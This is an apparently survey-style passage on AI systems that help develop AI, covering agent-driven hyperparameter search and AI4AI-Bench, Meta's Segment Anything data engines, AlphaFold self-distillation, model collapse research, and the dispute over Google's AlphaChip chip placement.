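The agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, effectively tied with TPE, because the gap between them was far smaller than the variation between runs. Ferreira and colleagues did not count the time language models took to generate suggestions, so in practice TPE would have finished sooner.

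The best method was a hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues named Centaur. CMA-ES runs the search, but in about 30 per cent of trials a language model receives the state of the search and can replace the proposed settings. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 examples at a time and the language model changed this to 64, which suits the hardware better. When a mid-sized language model handled 80 per cent of the trials, Centaur did worse than CMA-ES alone. The language model's general knowledge helped most when a conventional program kept track of the results.

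Ferreira and colleagues tested only the 50-million-parameter model, so their ranking may not hold at larger sizes. In this setting, the agent's free rewriting worked about as well as careful tuning with TPE. They did not sort the agent's edits by type, so the edits could have been of any kind.

### AI4AI-Bench

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that autoresearch's edits behave like hyperparameter search and lose to CMA-ES and TPE. That goes somewhat beyond Ferreira and colleagues' evidence, in which the agent with Claude Opus 4.6 finished slightly ahead of CMA-ES. Chi and colleagues then did the sorting that the earlier comparison lacked.

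Chi and colleagues' benchmark consists of ten research projects, each with a working training algorithm and a starting model of up to 7 billion parameters. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, using a quick approximate test. The researchers then run its code from the beginning, for up to 12 hours, and score the result with a test the agent could not use. A score of 0.1 means the agent's version did as well as the original algorithm, and 1.0 is a perfect result.

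Six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made 290 attempts at various settings. The average score was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the project worse.

A separate language model classified 263 of the submissions by what they changed. In 141, the agent changed only the run's settings, such as its length or hyperparameters. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through its objective, update rule or training data, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. The better agents made such changes more often, so part of the gap reflects the agents' ability rather than the type of change.

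The biggest successes were also specific to their problems. In a project that trained a model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the original algorithm solved 17 per cent of the test boards. Several agents replaced its trial-and-error learning with imitation of correct solutions and solved every board. The change was sensible, but it requires a program that can generate correct solutions, which most problems lack. Two other projects are closer to the way companies improve language models. One trained a small model to write code, and the other taught a small model mathematics from a larger one. No submission raised the score on either by more than about 1.3 percentage points. Chi and colleagues tested each algorithm only on the model used in its project, so nobody knows whether the successful changes would help a larger one.

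### Limits that people set

A search can return only what its search space contains. Zoph and Le's image search chose among convolutional layers, pooling and connections, so it could never have produced the transformer, which Google researchers designed by hand in 2017. One of ENAS's search spaces contained 1.6 × 10²⁹ possible networks, but all of them were built from the same six operations. People had already made the most important decisions by choosing operations that worked, which is also why random search did so well.

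Widening the search space can make good designs harder to find, as Zoph and Le found when they let the controller choose how far filters move. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, widened the space much further by assembling learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered a simple neural network trained by gradients, a striking result for a search that started from almost nothing, though researchers had known that method for decades. Most of the programs tested in such a wide space do nothing useful.

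Language models ease this trade-off because they have learned from human code and papers which programs are likely to work. The same knowledge also makes them favor familiar ideas. This may explain why so few of ASI-Evolve's successful designs were novel, and why so many agents in AI4AI-Bench adjusted settings instead of changing the algorithm.

People also choose the test, and a test that uses little computing power can rule out good designs, just as a narrow search space can. Autoresearch tests each edit for five minutes, so it would reject a change that slows learning at first but improves results after a day. ASI-Evolve would discard a design that works well only with more than 20 million parameters. Longer or larger tests would catch more of these cases, but they use computing power that could have gone to trying other designs.

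## Models that make training data for the next model: image segmentation and protein structure

Architecture searches and tuning programs usually start from an existing training set. For many narrow tasks, including image segmentation, preparing that set is the expensive part because people have to label every example. The labels for segmentation are masks, which mark exactly the pixels that belong to an object such as a cup or a wheel. The web holds billions of photographs but very few masks.

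A data engine reduces the work of labeling data by having a model draft the labels. People check or correct the drafts, and developers train the next version of the model on the resulting labels. If that version drafts better labels, people have less to correct in the next round.

### Segment Anything

Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, describe the best-known data engine, which they built at Meta. Their model, SAM, takes a prompt, such as a click on an object, and returns a mask. They trained the first version on public datasets and then collected new masks in three stages:

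| Stage | Who makes the masks | Retrainings | Human time per mask | New masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Annotators, using SAM | 6 | 34 seconds, falling to 14 | 4.3 million |
| Semi-automatic | SAM first, then annotators add what it missed | 5 | 34 seconds | 5.9 million |
| Fully automatic | SAM alone | – | none | 1.1 billion |

In the assisted stage, professional annotators clicked on objects and fixed SAM's masks with brush and eraser tools. Once the annotators had made enough masks, the researchers retrained SAM on the new masks alone, and they repeated this as more came in. By the end of the stage, annotators took an average of 14 seconds per mask, 6.5 times faster than for COCO, an older collection of labelled photographs.

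The better model was probably the main reason for the improvement, but the researchers also moved to a larger network during the stage, and the annotators had time to get used to the tool. The work also became harder, because annotators labelled the most prominent objects first and the number of masks per image rose from 20 to 44. The saving on objects of equal difficulty may therefore have been larger than these averages suggest.

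The semi-automatic stage shows why time per mask can be a misleading measure. A program filled in the objects it could detect confidently, and annotators labelled only the rest. Their average time per mask rose back to 34 seconds because these objects were harder, but the number of masks per image, including the automatic ones, rose from 44 to 72. Annotators were now spending their time on the objects from which SAM had the most to learn.

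In the last stage, the program prompted SAM with a grid of 1,024 points on each of 11 million photographs. A point on a shirt could refer to a button, the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returned several masks for each point and estimated how accurate each one was. The program kept a mask only if the estimate was high and the mask was stable, meaning its outline hardly moved when the program slightly changed the cutoff for including a pixel. It then removed duplicates. At 14 seconds per mask, people would have needed about 4.3 million hours to draw the 1.1 billion masks, or more than 2,000 years of full-time work for one person.

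To check the quality, the researchers asked annotators to improve every mask in 500 randomly chosen images, about 50,000 masks. They compared each automatic mask with its corrected version by intersection over union, the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 90 pixels cover 110, so they score 90/110, or 82 per cent. In 94 per cent of cases, the two versions scored above 90 per cent. The researchers compared this with earlier estimates that masks drawn by two annotators score 85 to 91 per cent. That comparison favours SAM, because an annotator who starts from a finished mask has little reason to move an outline that already looks right. The check also covered only the masks SAM had made, so it did not measure how many objects SAM had missed.

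In a more direct test, SAM's accuracy on 23 other datasets improved as the masks from each stage were added to its training data. A version trained only on automatic masks scored about half a percentage point lower than one trained on all the masks, so the researchers used only automatic masks for the final model. But a version trained on 1 million of the 11 million photographs did about as well as one trained on them all.

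### Following objects through video

Meta's researchers then used SAM to label data for its successor. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the task to video, where the model has to follow an object from frame to frame. In the first phase, annotators used the original SAM to outline the object in every frame. In the second, they outlined it in one frame, an early version of SAM 2 extended the mask through the video, and they redrew it wherever it was wrong. In the third, a fuller version of SAM 2 had a memory of the object, so a click or two was often enough to fix a mistake.

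| Phase | Time per frame | Frames people edited | Retrainings | Accuracy after adding the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | – | – | – | 62.5 |
| 1. SAM on every frame | 37.8 seconds | 100% | – | 66.9 |
| 2. SAM and an early SAM 2 | 7.4 seconds | 23% | 2 | 70.9 |
| 3. Full SAM 2 | 4.5 seconds | 19% | 5 | 71.2 |
| Automatic masks | – | – | – | 71.5 |

The accuracy column gives the average score out of 100 on nine video datasets that the model had not trained on. The amount of training was the same in every row, so the differences come from the data.

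Labelling became 8.4 times faster, mostly because the tool could now carry a mask between frames. If annotators edit 23 per cent of frames at the old speed of 37.8 seconds, the average is 8.8 seconds per frame, close to the 7.4 that Ravi and colleagues measured. Retraining and a better design then made a smaller difference. If unedited frames took no time, the work on each edited frame fell from about 32 seconds in the second phase to 24 in the third. Ravi and colleagues changed the design and the training data together, so their figures don't show how much each one helped.

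The faster methods were also slightly less accurate. In the third phase, 89 per cent of masks closely matched the frame-by-frame masks from the first phase, but only 73 per cent of masks for small objects did. To guard against this, Ravi and colleagues had a separate group of annotators judge every mask sequence and send back the poor ones. They also made their test data with the slow first-phase method, so that SAM 2 would not be tested on labels it had helped to make.

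The first two phases raised accuracy on the nine outside datasets by 4.4 and 4.0 points, but the third raised it by only 0.3, even though it produced about three times as many labelled objects as the second. The third phase added 3.7 points on test videos from Meta's own collection, so some of what SAM 2 learned in the later phases seems to have been specific to that kind of video.

Ravi and colleagues also tried training on about a quarter of the data. The examples that annotators had edited most worked better than a random selection, though not as well as the full dataset. This is probably because edited examples contain something the model got wrong, while unedited ones mostly repeat what it could already do.

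### AI checkers in SAM 3

SAM 3 takes a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outlines everything in an image or video that matches. This makes labelling its training data harder, because someone has to judge whether each outline is good and whether any matching object is missing. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, used other models for much of this judging.

At first, people did all the checking, on 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The researchers then trained two AI checkers on these decisions, one for each judgment. They built both from Llama 3.2, a general-purpose Meta model that reads images and text. From then on, a language model proposed phrases, SAM 3 drew masks, the checkers accepted or rejected the masks, and people corrected the failures. The researchers retrained SAM 3 six times in this phase. In the next phase, they retrained it seven more times and the checkers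 three times.

They timed four ways of labelling the same images of food and drink, a subject they had left out of the training of both SAM 3 and the checkers:

| Method | Phrase matches something | Phrase matches nothing | Average for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw every mask | 236 seconds | 71 seconds | 90 seconds |
| People start from SAM 3's masks | 205 seconds | 70 seconds | 86 seconds |
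| People check and correct in separate steps | 207 seconds | 30 seconds | 50 seconds |
| AI checks, people correct | 152 seconds | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |

SAM 3's drafts saved only 4 of the original 90 seconds. Splitting the job into separate steps saved another 36 seconds. The drafts and human checkers stayed the same, so this saving came from how people organised the work. AI checkers then saved another 27 seconds, which doubled the speed.

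Most of that doubling came from phrases that matched nothing in the image, which made up 88.5 per cent of the mix. These cases accounted for about 21 of the 27 seconds, because a checker usually only had to confirm that the object was absent. When the phrase did match something, people still had to fix masks by hand, and labelling became only about 36 per cent faster. A project with few unmatched phrases would gain much less from the same checkers.

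Carion and colleagues used phrases that fooled one version of SAM 3 to train the next. They looked for phrases that were wrong for an image but close to right, such as "tabby cat" for a photograph of a Siamese cat, and kept those for which the model wrongly marked something. In a small training run, adding 30 of these phrases to each image raised SAM 3's score from 28.3 to 43.0 on a 100-point scale that combines recognising an object with outlining it.

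The checkers were about as accurate as human annotators, with accuracy measured as agreement with the majority of other annotators. They scored 77.7 per cent on judging masks, against 75 per cent for a human, and 81.1 per cent on judging completeness, against 81.8 per cent for a human. By this measure, a mistake that most people make would count as a right answer, and the checkers would learn it from their training data.

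For video, however, annotators took 40 per cent longer when they checked and repaired SAM 3's drafts than when they drew the objects from scratch, at about 54 minutes for each pair of a video and a phrase instead of 38. They also found 9 per cent more objects when they started from the drafts.

Across the three projects, better tools helped produce further improvements. SAM labelled the first data for SAM 2. Annotators on SAM 3 used the original SAM to correct images and SAM 2 to correct videos. Carion and colleagues say labelling sped up as SAM 3 and its checkers improved, because people had fewer errors to fix. But their timings come from one version of the data engine, so they don't show how much each round of retraining contributed to the speedup.

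### AlphaFold's training on its own predictions

Labels are even scarcer in structural biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which is the label. Measuring one structure can take months or years. By 2021, laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the amino acid sequences of billions.

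AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that won the CASP prediction contest in 2020, learned partly from its own predictions. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, call this self-distillation. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on structures that laboratories have measured, from a public archive called the Protein Data Bank.
2. Use it to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences.
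3. Keep only the predictions in which the network has high confidence.
4. Train the same design again from scratch on a mixture of measured and predicted structures.

A network can learn from the answers of an identical one because the second network has a harder task. AlphaFold relies on comparing a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often close together in the folded shape. During training, the program gives the second network only part of the protein and some of its relatives, so it has to match the first network's answer with less evidence.

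Jumper and colleagues report that self-distillation made AlphaFold considerably more accurate, but that the same design is highly accurate even when trained only on measured structures. Self-distillation therefore improved a system that was already strong. In the contest, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8. The redesigned network probably accounts for most of that lead. Jumper and colleagues describe only one round of self-distillation, so we can't tell from their work whether a second would have helped.

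The third step works only if the network's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy. Jumper and colleagues tested this on 10,795 protein chains that laboratories measured after AlphaFold's training data was collected. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. A filter based on confidence removes many bad predictions but will let through some that have high confidence scores.

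### Predicted structures in protein design

AlphaFold could also produce training data for other systems. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues used it to predict structures for almost all human proteins (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, 2021). They report that, after decades of work, laboratory structures covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins.

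Chloe Hsu and colleagues used predictions like these as training data in *Learning Inverse Folding from Millions of Predicted Structures* (2022). Inverse folding, the reverse of AlphaFold's task, means finding a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a given shape. Researchers need this step to design new proteins. Earlier systems had learned from measured structures. Hsu and colleagues added AlphaFold 2's predictions for 12 million sequences, which made the training set almost a thousand times larger.

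Sequence recovery is the share of positions at which a system picks the same amino acid as the natural protein. The system trained with the extra data recovered 51 per cent on shapes unlike those in its training data, almost 10 percentage points more than existing methods. Its network was also larger, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.

In the same year, a group at the University of Washington published ProteinMPNN, an inverse-folding system trained only on measured structures. It recovered 52.4 per cent of the original amino acids, compared with 32.9 per cent for Rosetta, an older method based largely on physics. The two groups used different test proteins, so their results can't be used to rank the two systems, but a well-designed system could reach about the same level without AlphaFold's predictions.

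Sequence recovery is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because many different sequences can fold into nearly the same shape. A system could score badly and still produce proteins that work, so laboratory tests are needed to tell whether they do. In *Improving de novo Protein Binder Design with Deep Learning* (2023), Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues designed proteins to attach to a chosen target and used AlphaFold 2 or a similar system to discard designs that seemed unlikely to fold or bind as intended. This raised the share that worked in the laboratory nearly tenfold.

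AlphaFold served there as an evaluator, an automatic test that scores each candidate, and supplied no training data. BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, also uses AlphaFold 2 to improve the candidates. It uses automatic differentiation to calculate how a small change in the sequence would affect AlphaFold's predicted binding, then adjusts the sequence accordingly, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. Between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs bound in laboratory tests, depending on the target. In protein design, the laboratory evidence for AlphaFold's value as an evaluator is stronger than the evidence for its value as a source of training data.

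Later structure predictors also trained on the predictions of earlier ones. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, tended to invent compact shapes for parts of proteins that are actually disordered. Its developers reduced this by adding predictions from an earlier version to the training data, in which such regions appear as long, open loops. In 2025, researchers at Apple trained SimpleFold on about 9 million predicted structures along with measured ones. It came close to the accuracy of leading systems with a much simpler network than AlphaFold's, so the predictions helped pass on some of AlphaFold's ability to a simpler design.

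### Model collapse

Training on a model's output can also go badly wrong. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of a model learns from text written by the one before. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which the researchers used to train the next model. They repeated the process for several generations and ran the experiment five times.

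Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations of the model were trained only on generated text, perplexity rose again, though they still learned part of the task. Their writing also drifted off topic. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture, but by the fifth generation the text was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

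Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse, and trace it to three kinds of error. A finite sample leaves out some rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model. The first matters most, and a simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose a certain kind of sentence makes up one in a thousand in the original text, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences written by the last. The chance that a sample contains none of them is

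(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So there is a 37 per cent chance that this kind of sentence disappears in the first round. If it does, a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. Common cases survive much longer. Shumailov and colleagues also prove that when a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to a fixed-size sample from the previous curve, the spread shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

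A second version of the experiment mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original articles at every generation, and performance fell only slightly. These models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original articles may not account for the entire difference.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues questioned the set-up of earlier collapse experiments, because developers rarely throw away old data when they get new data. When the researchers kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, collapse no longer occurred.

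The arithmetic is clearest for a model that does nothing except estimate an average. Suppose every batch of data has the same size and adds its own random error. If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after ten rounds the expected squared error is ten times what it was after the first. If the batches accumulate, the second round's new error counts for only a half, the third's for a third, and so on. Relative to the first round, the expected squared error after n rounds is

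1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This comes to about 1.55 after ten rounds, and however long the process runs, it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulating generated data kept the expected squared error bounded but still increased it by half, whereas ten batches of real data would have cut it to a tenth of its first-round value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulation added so much synthetic data that the final model did worse than one trained only on real data. It also cites a result by Bertrand and colleagues that collapse does not occur if the synthetic share stays small. A regular supply of new real data also prevented collapse in studies listed by *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which attributes collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

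Researchers still disagree about collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes it as a process that persists in larger models and that even a tiny share of synthetic data can set off. Part of the dispute is over whether "collapse" means errors that grow without limit, which accumulating data prevents, or worse performance than a model trained on the same amount of real data, which it does not prevent.

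### Why the data engines did not collapse

In the model-collapse experiments, each model learned from text the previous one had generated, without any selection. One difference is that SAM and AlphaFold supplied only the labels, while the inputs were photographs taken by people and protein sequences found in nature. When SAM failed to outline an unusual object, the object was still in the photograph, where an annotator or a later version of SAM could find it.

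The data engines also filtered their output. Suppose a model labels 100 objects and gets 80 right. A filter that passes 90 per cent of the right labels and 20 per cent of the wrong ones keeps 72 right labels and 4 wrong ones, so the share of right labels rises from 80 to about 95 per cent. A filter whose score was unrelated to accuracy would leave the share at 80 per cent, however strict it was. The drawback of filtering is that the labels it removes tend to be for hard cases, which is why the semi-automatic stage of Segment Anything, in which people labelled the objects SAM had missed, was so useful.

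Carion and colleagues tested the effect of filtering directly. They took the version of SAM 3 that had never trained on food and drink and prepared three sets of training data on that subject. The first contained SAM 3's own masks, unchecked. For the second, AI checkers removed the bad masks and the incomplete images. For the third, people did the checking and corrected anything incomplete. The unchecked masks improved SAM 3 only a little. The AI-checked set worked slightly less well than the human-checked one at first, but it caught up as the data grew and needed no new human labelling.

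With enough AI-checked data, the new model outperformed the combination of SAM 3 and checkers that had labelled its training data. Carion and colleagues attribute this to the human-checked data on other subjects that they had mixed in equal proportion with the new data. Without this added data, all three sets gave worse results, and the gap between AI-checked and human-checked data grew. This fits the finding that models do better when developers keep their real data. The checkers had also learned from millions of human decisions, so people had contributed indirectly to the AI-checked set.

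Human-checked data still improved SAM 3 more than fully automatic data did. In short training runs, a model trained only on existing public datasets scored 23.7. Adding the automatic data raised the score to 32.8, adding the human-checked data raised it to 45.5, and adding both raised it to 47.4. One per cent of the automatic data was enough to reach 30.1, about 70 per cent of the gain from the full automatic set.

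The last safeguard is to test the model against measurements that do not depend on it. Laboratories determine protein structures without using AlphaFold, and CASP's organisers use unpublished structures, so a version that had merely become more confident in its own mistakes would score badly. Ravi and colleagues' test videos are a weaker check, because the people who labelled them frame by frame used the original SAM. The AI checkers in SAM 3 are weaker still. Their developers trained them on the same kind of human judgments as SAM 3 itself, so the two may share some errors.

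### How far the gains carried

Other researchers have used SAM to label data for their own narrow systems. *Segment Anything for Videos* (2024), a survey, describes tools that use SAM to outline text in video frames and to label video in specialised fields where labels are scarce. It also covers EVA-VOS, an annotation method that came close to the quality of human labels and was 3.5 times faster than traditional annotation. *SAMannot* (2026) adapts SAM 2 to run on ordinary computers with a person's guidance, so people can label long videos without sending them to an outside company. These tools extend the gains to many more projects, though all of them still involve finding things in pictures.

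Even there, the gains have limits. SAM 3 has trouble with unfamiliar fine distinctions, such as types of aircraft and medical terms, and with unusual kinds of image, such as thermal ones. It needs new training data for these, though often only a small amount. Mintun and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a model for segmentation has an "inherently limited scope", because segmentation is only one part of computer vision.

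AlphaFold likewise mostly influenced protein research. Its predictions and scores helped researchers build better protein predictors and design new proteins, which may prove very valuable in medicine. This work did not give developers better segmentation masks, faster chips or more efficient training software.

SAM 3 can help with more kinds of tasks when a general-purpose model uses it as a tool. Carion and colleagues connected it to several language models, which turned complicated requests into simple phrases, checked the masks it returned and tried again if they were wrong. The language models did the reasoning, and SAM 3 still only found and outlined objects. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this combination scored 77.0 on a test of requests that require reasoning, compared with 65.0 for the best earlier system.

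## AI that helps design the chips AI runs on

A better chip can help almost any AI project, whereas better masks mostly help computer vision and better protein structures mostly help biology. Neural networks run on graphics chips or on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that networks use most. Google designs its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). If an AI system helps engineers make the next accelerator faster or cheaper, developers can train and run better models, which may help with a later accelerator. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) predicted this "symbiotic relationship between hardware and AI" in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

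### From specification to silicon

Yu (2021) describes the stages of chip design in *Placement in Advanced Technology Nodes*. Engineers first specify what the chip has to do and choose its architecture, meaning its main parts and how they connect. Then they write a register-transfer level (RTL) description, which is code that states which values move between the chip's registers (tiny memories) at each tick of its clock and what happens to them on the way. Software turns the RTL into a list of logic gates and connections, a step called synthesis. In physical design, engineers and their tools decide where each part goes on the silicon and route the wires. After final checks, known as sign-off, the company sends the layout to a factory, a step called tape-out.

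Engineers judge the result by power, performance and area (PPA): how much electricity the chip uses, how fast it works and how much silicon it takes up. Smaller chips are usually cheaper because more of them fit on one silicon wafer. The three goals often conflict. For example, a circuit with more gates can finish a multiplication in fewer clock ticks, but the extra gates take up space and use power.

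An automated search also needs an evaluator, and some stages have much better ones than others:

| Stage | What it produces | How designers can test a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The main parts and their sizes | Simulate the expected workloads, which requires guesses about future models |
| RTL | Code describing the circuits | Simulation or formal proof shows whether it works, but PPA depends on later stages |
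| Synthesis | A list of gates and connections | Software can prove that it matches the RTL and estimate its PPA |
| Physical design | A layout | Detailed tools take hours, and fast estimates are less accurate |
| Sign-off | A layout ready for the factory | Standard commercial tools check timing and other requirements |
| Manufacture and testing | Finished chips | Engineers measure the chips themselves, months later |

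Rewriting a working circuit is especially well suited to automation, because the old RTL specifies exactly what the new RTL must do, and software can often prove the two behave identically. A circuit written from an English description has no such reference, so its tests catch only the kinds of mistakes someone thought to test for.

Layouts are harder to search. Commercial tools take many hours, sometimes over a day, to evaluate one layout, and the method Mirhoseini and colleagues used needs hundreds of thousands of examples. A search therefore relies on a quick estimate, usually of total wire length. Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI for Systems*, point out that this estimate ignores congestion, timing and power supply. They reviewed more than 275 papers and found the same difficulty from software to silicon: AI produces candidates faster than anyone can test them.

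Chip-design researcher Igor Markov argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that people have to decide what counts as good before AI can design a whole architecture. If someone asks a model for the best chip for AI without defining "best" exactly, he says, it could produce anything.

### AlphaChip

Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google built AlphaChip to place components on chips. Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks. Each block contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. Connected parts should be close together, because long wires slow signals and waste power. But if the parts are too crowded, there is no room for the wires.

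AlphaChip treats placement as a sequence of moves, one for each macro:

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, typically about 30 squares by 30.
2. A neural network takes the largest macro and gives each square a probability. The program rules out squares where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, then places it.
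3. The program repeats this for each remaining macro, in order of size.
4. A simpler method places the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull parts together and pushes overlapping parts apart.
5. The program scores the finished layout and adjusts the network to make the moves in good layouts more likely, much as Zoph and Le's program adjusted its controller.

A block with 133 macros and 900 squares has about 10³⁹³ possible arrangements, before the program rules out overlaps. AlphaChip receives no reward until the last macro is in place. In the 2020 version, the final reward is

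R = −(wirelength) − 0.01 × (congestion)

The program estimates the length of a connection by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle around the connected parts. If the parts lie at (2, 3), (6, 4) and (5, 9), the rectangle is 4 squares wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 10. Congestion is the average demand for wiring space in the most crowded tenth of the grid. On one TPU block, AlphaChip's layout had a scaled wirelength of 0.047 and a congestion of 0.87, which gives a reward of about −0.056.

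Most placement programs start afresh with every block, but AlphaChip can use what it learned from earlier ones. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained a network to predict the scores of 10,000 layouts, so that it would learn which features of a block matter. They then built this network into AlphaChip and trained the whole system on up to 20 TPU blocks. After this pre-training, AlphaChip could place an unfamiliar block in less than a second, and a few hours of further training on that block improved the layout. Results also improved as the number of pre-training blocks rose from 2 to 5 to 20. Google can therefore use blocks from each chip it designs to train AlphaChip for the next.

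Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks it had not seen. They compared it with simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout. Annealing keeps every improvement and sometimes a change for the worse, but less often as the search goes on. On average, its layouts had 14.4 per cent more wirelength and 24.1 per cent more congestion than AlphaChip's. RePlAce, a leading academic program, was faster than AlphaChip, but three of its five layouts were unusable because of poor timing or congestion.

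In a later version of the work, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote that engineers needed months to produce a manufacturable layout, and claimed that AlphaChip could match or beat human layouts in under six hours. The six hours cover only one stage of design and exclude pre-training, which took 48 hours but only has to be done once for many blocks.

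*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. It also reports that AlphaChip's lead over human experts grew with each chip. Practice on earlier chips could explain the growing lead, but Google also changed the software over those years.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers questioned whether AlphaChip beat the best alternatives or only weak versions of them, and whether anyone outside Google could reproduce the result. Google released code in January 2022, but supplied two important parts only as compiled programs, without source code. Nearly all the blocks in the *Nature* paper were confidential TPU designs.

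One challenge came from an unpublished study inside Google, *Stronger Baselines*, in which a better implementation of annealing beat an internal version of AlphaChip on different test blocks. A Google committee declined to publish the study in 2022, saying that the experiments did not support the conclusions.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, then ran an outside test and also concluded that annealing and human experts did better than AlphaChip. Markov combined these two studies in a 2024 critique in *Communications of the ACM*. He ran no new experiments, but argued that the *Nature* paper was irreproducible and accused its authors of selecting and misreporting results.

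Goldie and colleagues deny the accusations. They say Markov's critique did not disclose that he had co-written *Stronger Baselines* and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software. *Nature* reviewed the paper a second time and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Goldie and colleagues quote a letter in which one of the journal's editors wrote that little in the paper needed correcting. Most people in the dispute had a stake in it. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the San Diego study, had helped create RePlAce, and Goldie and colleagues were defending their own system.

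Their main reply to the San Diego group was that the 2023 test had not run AlphaChip properly. It left out pre-training, used much less computing power, stopped training too early on several blocks and used older manufacturing technologies. In the technologies they work with, they say, wires become congested at lower densities, so the scoring rule would need adjusting for older ones. Cheng and colleagues answered most of these objections in a peer-reviewed version published in late 2025, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*:

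| | *Nature* paper | 2023 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released version, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Processes gathering experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Manufacturing technology | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Smaller numbers in the last row mean newer technology. Cheng and colleagues kept eight GPUs because Google's researchers recommended that number in later work. They also doubled the training and improved the annealing program. Eighty copies of the program now search at once, periodically replacing the weaker layouts with copies of the best.

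One test used a 7 nm version of Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros. This was the only test block that Google had made public:

| Method | Estimated wirelength | Score used in training (lower is better) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 939 mm | 0.761 | 55 hours |
| Annealing | 804 mm | 0.750 | 11 hours |
| RePlAce | 952 mm | 1.219 | 2 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial program | 745 mm | 0.946 | 1 minute |
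| Human expert | 931 mm | 1.126 | – |

When Cheng and colleagues tested AlphaChip, it scored better than Google's published result for the same block, which suggests that they ran it correctly. But annealing scored slightly better than AlphaChip and produced wires 14 per cent shorter. AlphaChip also needed eight GPUs and hundreds of processor threads, while annealing ran on a single server.

Cheng and colleagues then tested three open-source designs, each in three manufacturing technologies, and took every layout through full routing. Annealing produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine cases and a better training score in six. AlphaChip more often did better on one timing measure, and it had the better training score in all three versions of the design with the most macros. Cadence's program produced the shortest wires in eight cases. Human experts generally beat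 AlphaChip on the two larger designs.

AlphaChip's training score was also a poor predictor of the final chip's quality. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good layouts by this score and by measurements taken after routing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the score's agreement was 0.40 with final wirelength and 0.05 and 0.09 with two measures of timing. The test included only layouts that already scored well, so the score may still be useful for rejecting bad layouts, but AlphaChip is meant to find the best ones.

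The evidence on pre-training was mixed. Goldie and colleagues report that an untrained AlphaChip took 48 hours on Ariane to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six. Cheng and colleagues saw no such difference. Pre-training did help on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, where AlphaChip failed to learn without it, but annealing again found a better layout.

One open objection is that, as The Decoder reported, Google's researchers advise users to pre-train AlphaChip on their own kind of block, and nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison on TPU blocks. In Google's own comparison in 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Goldie and colleagues could not name the programs because the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons.

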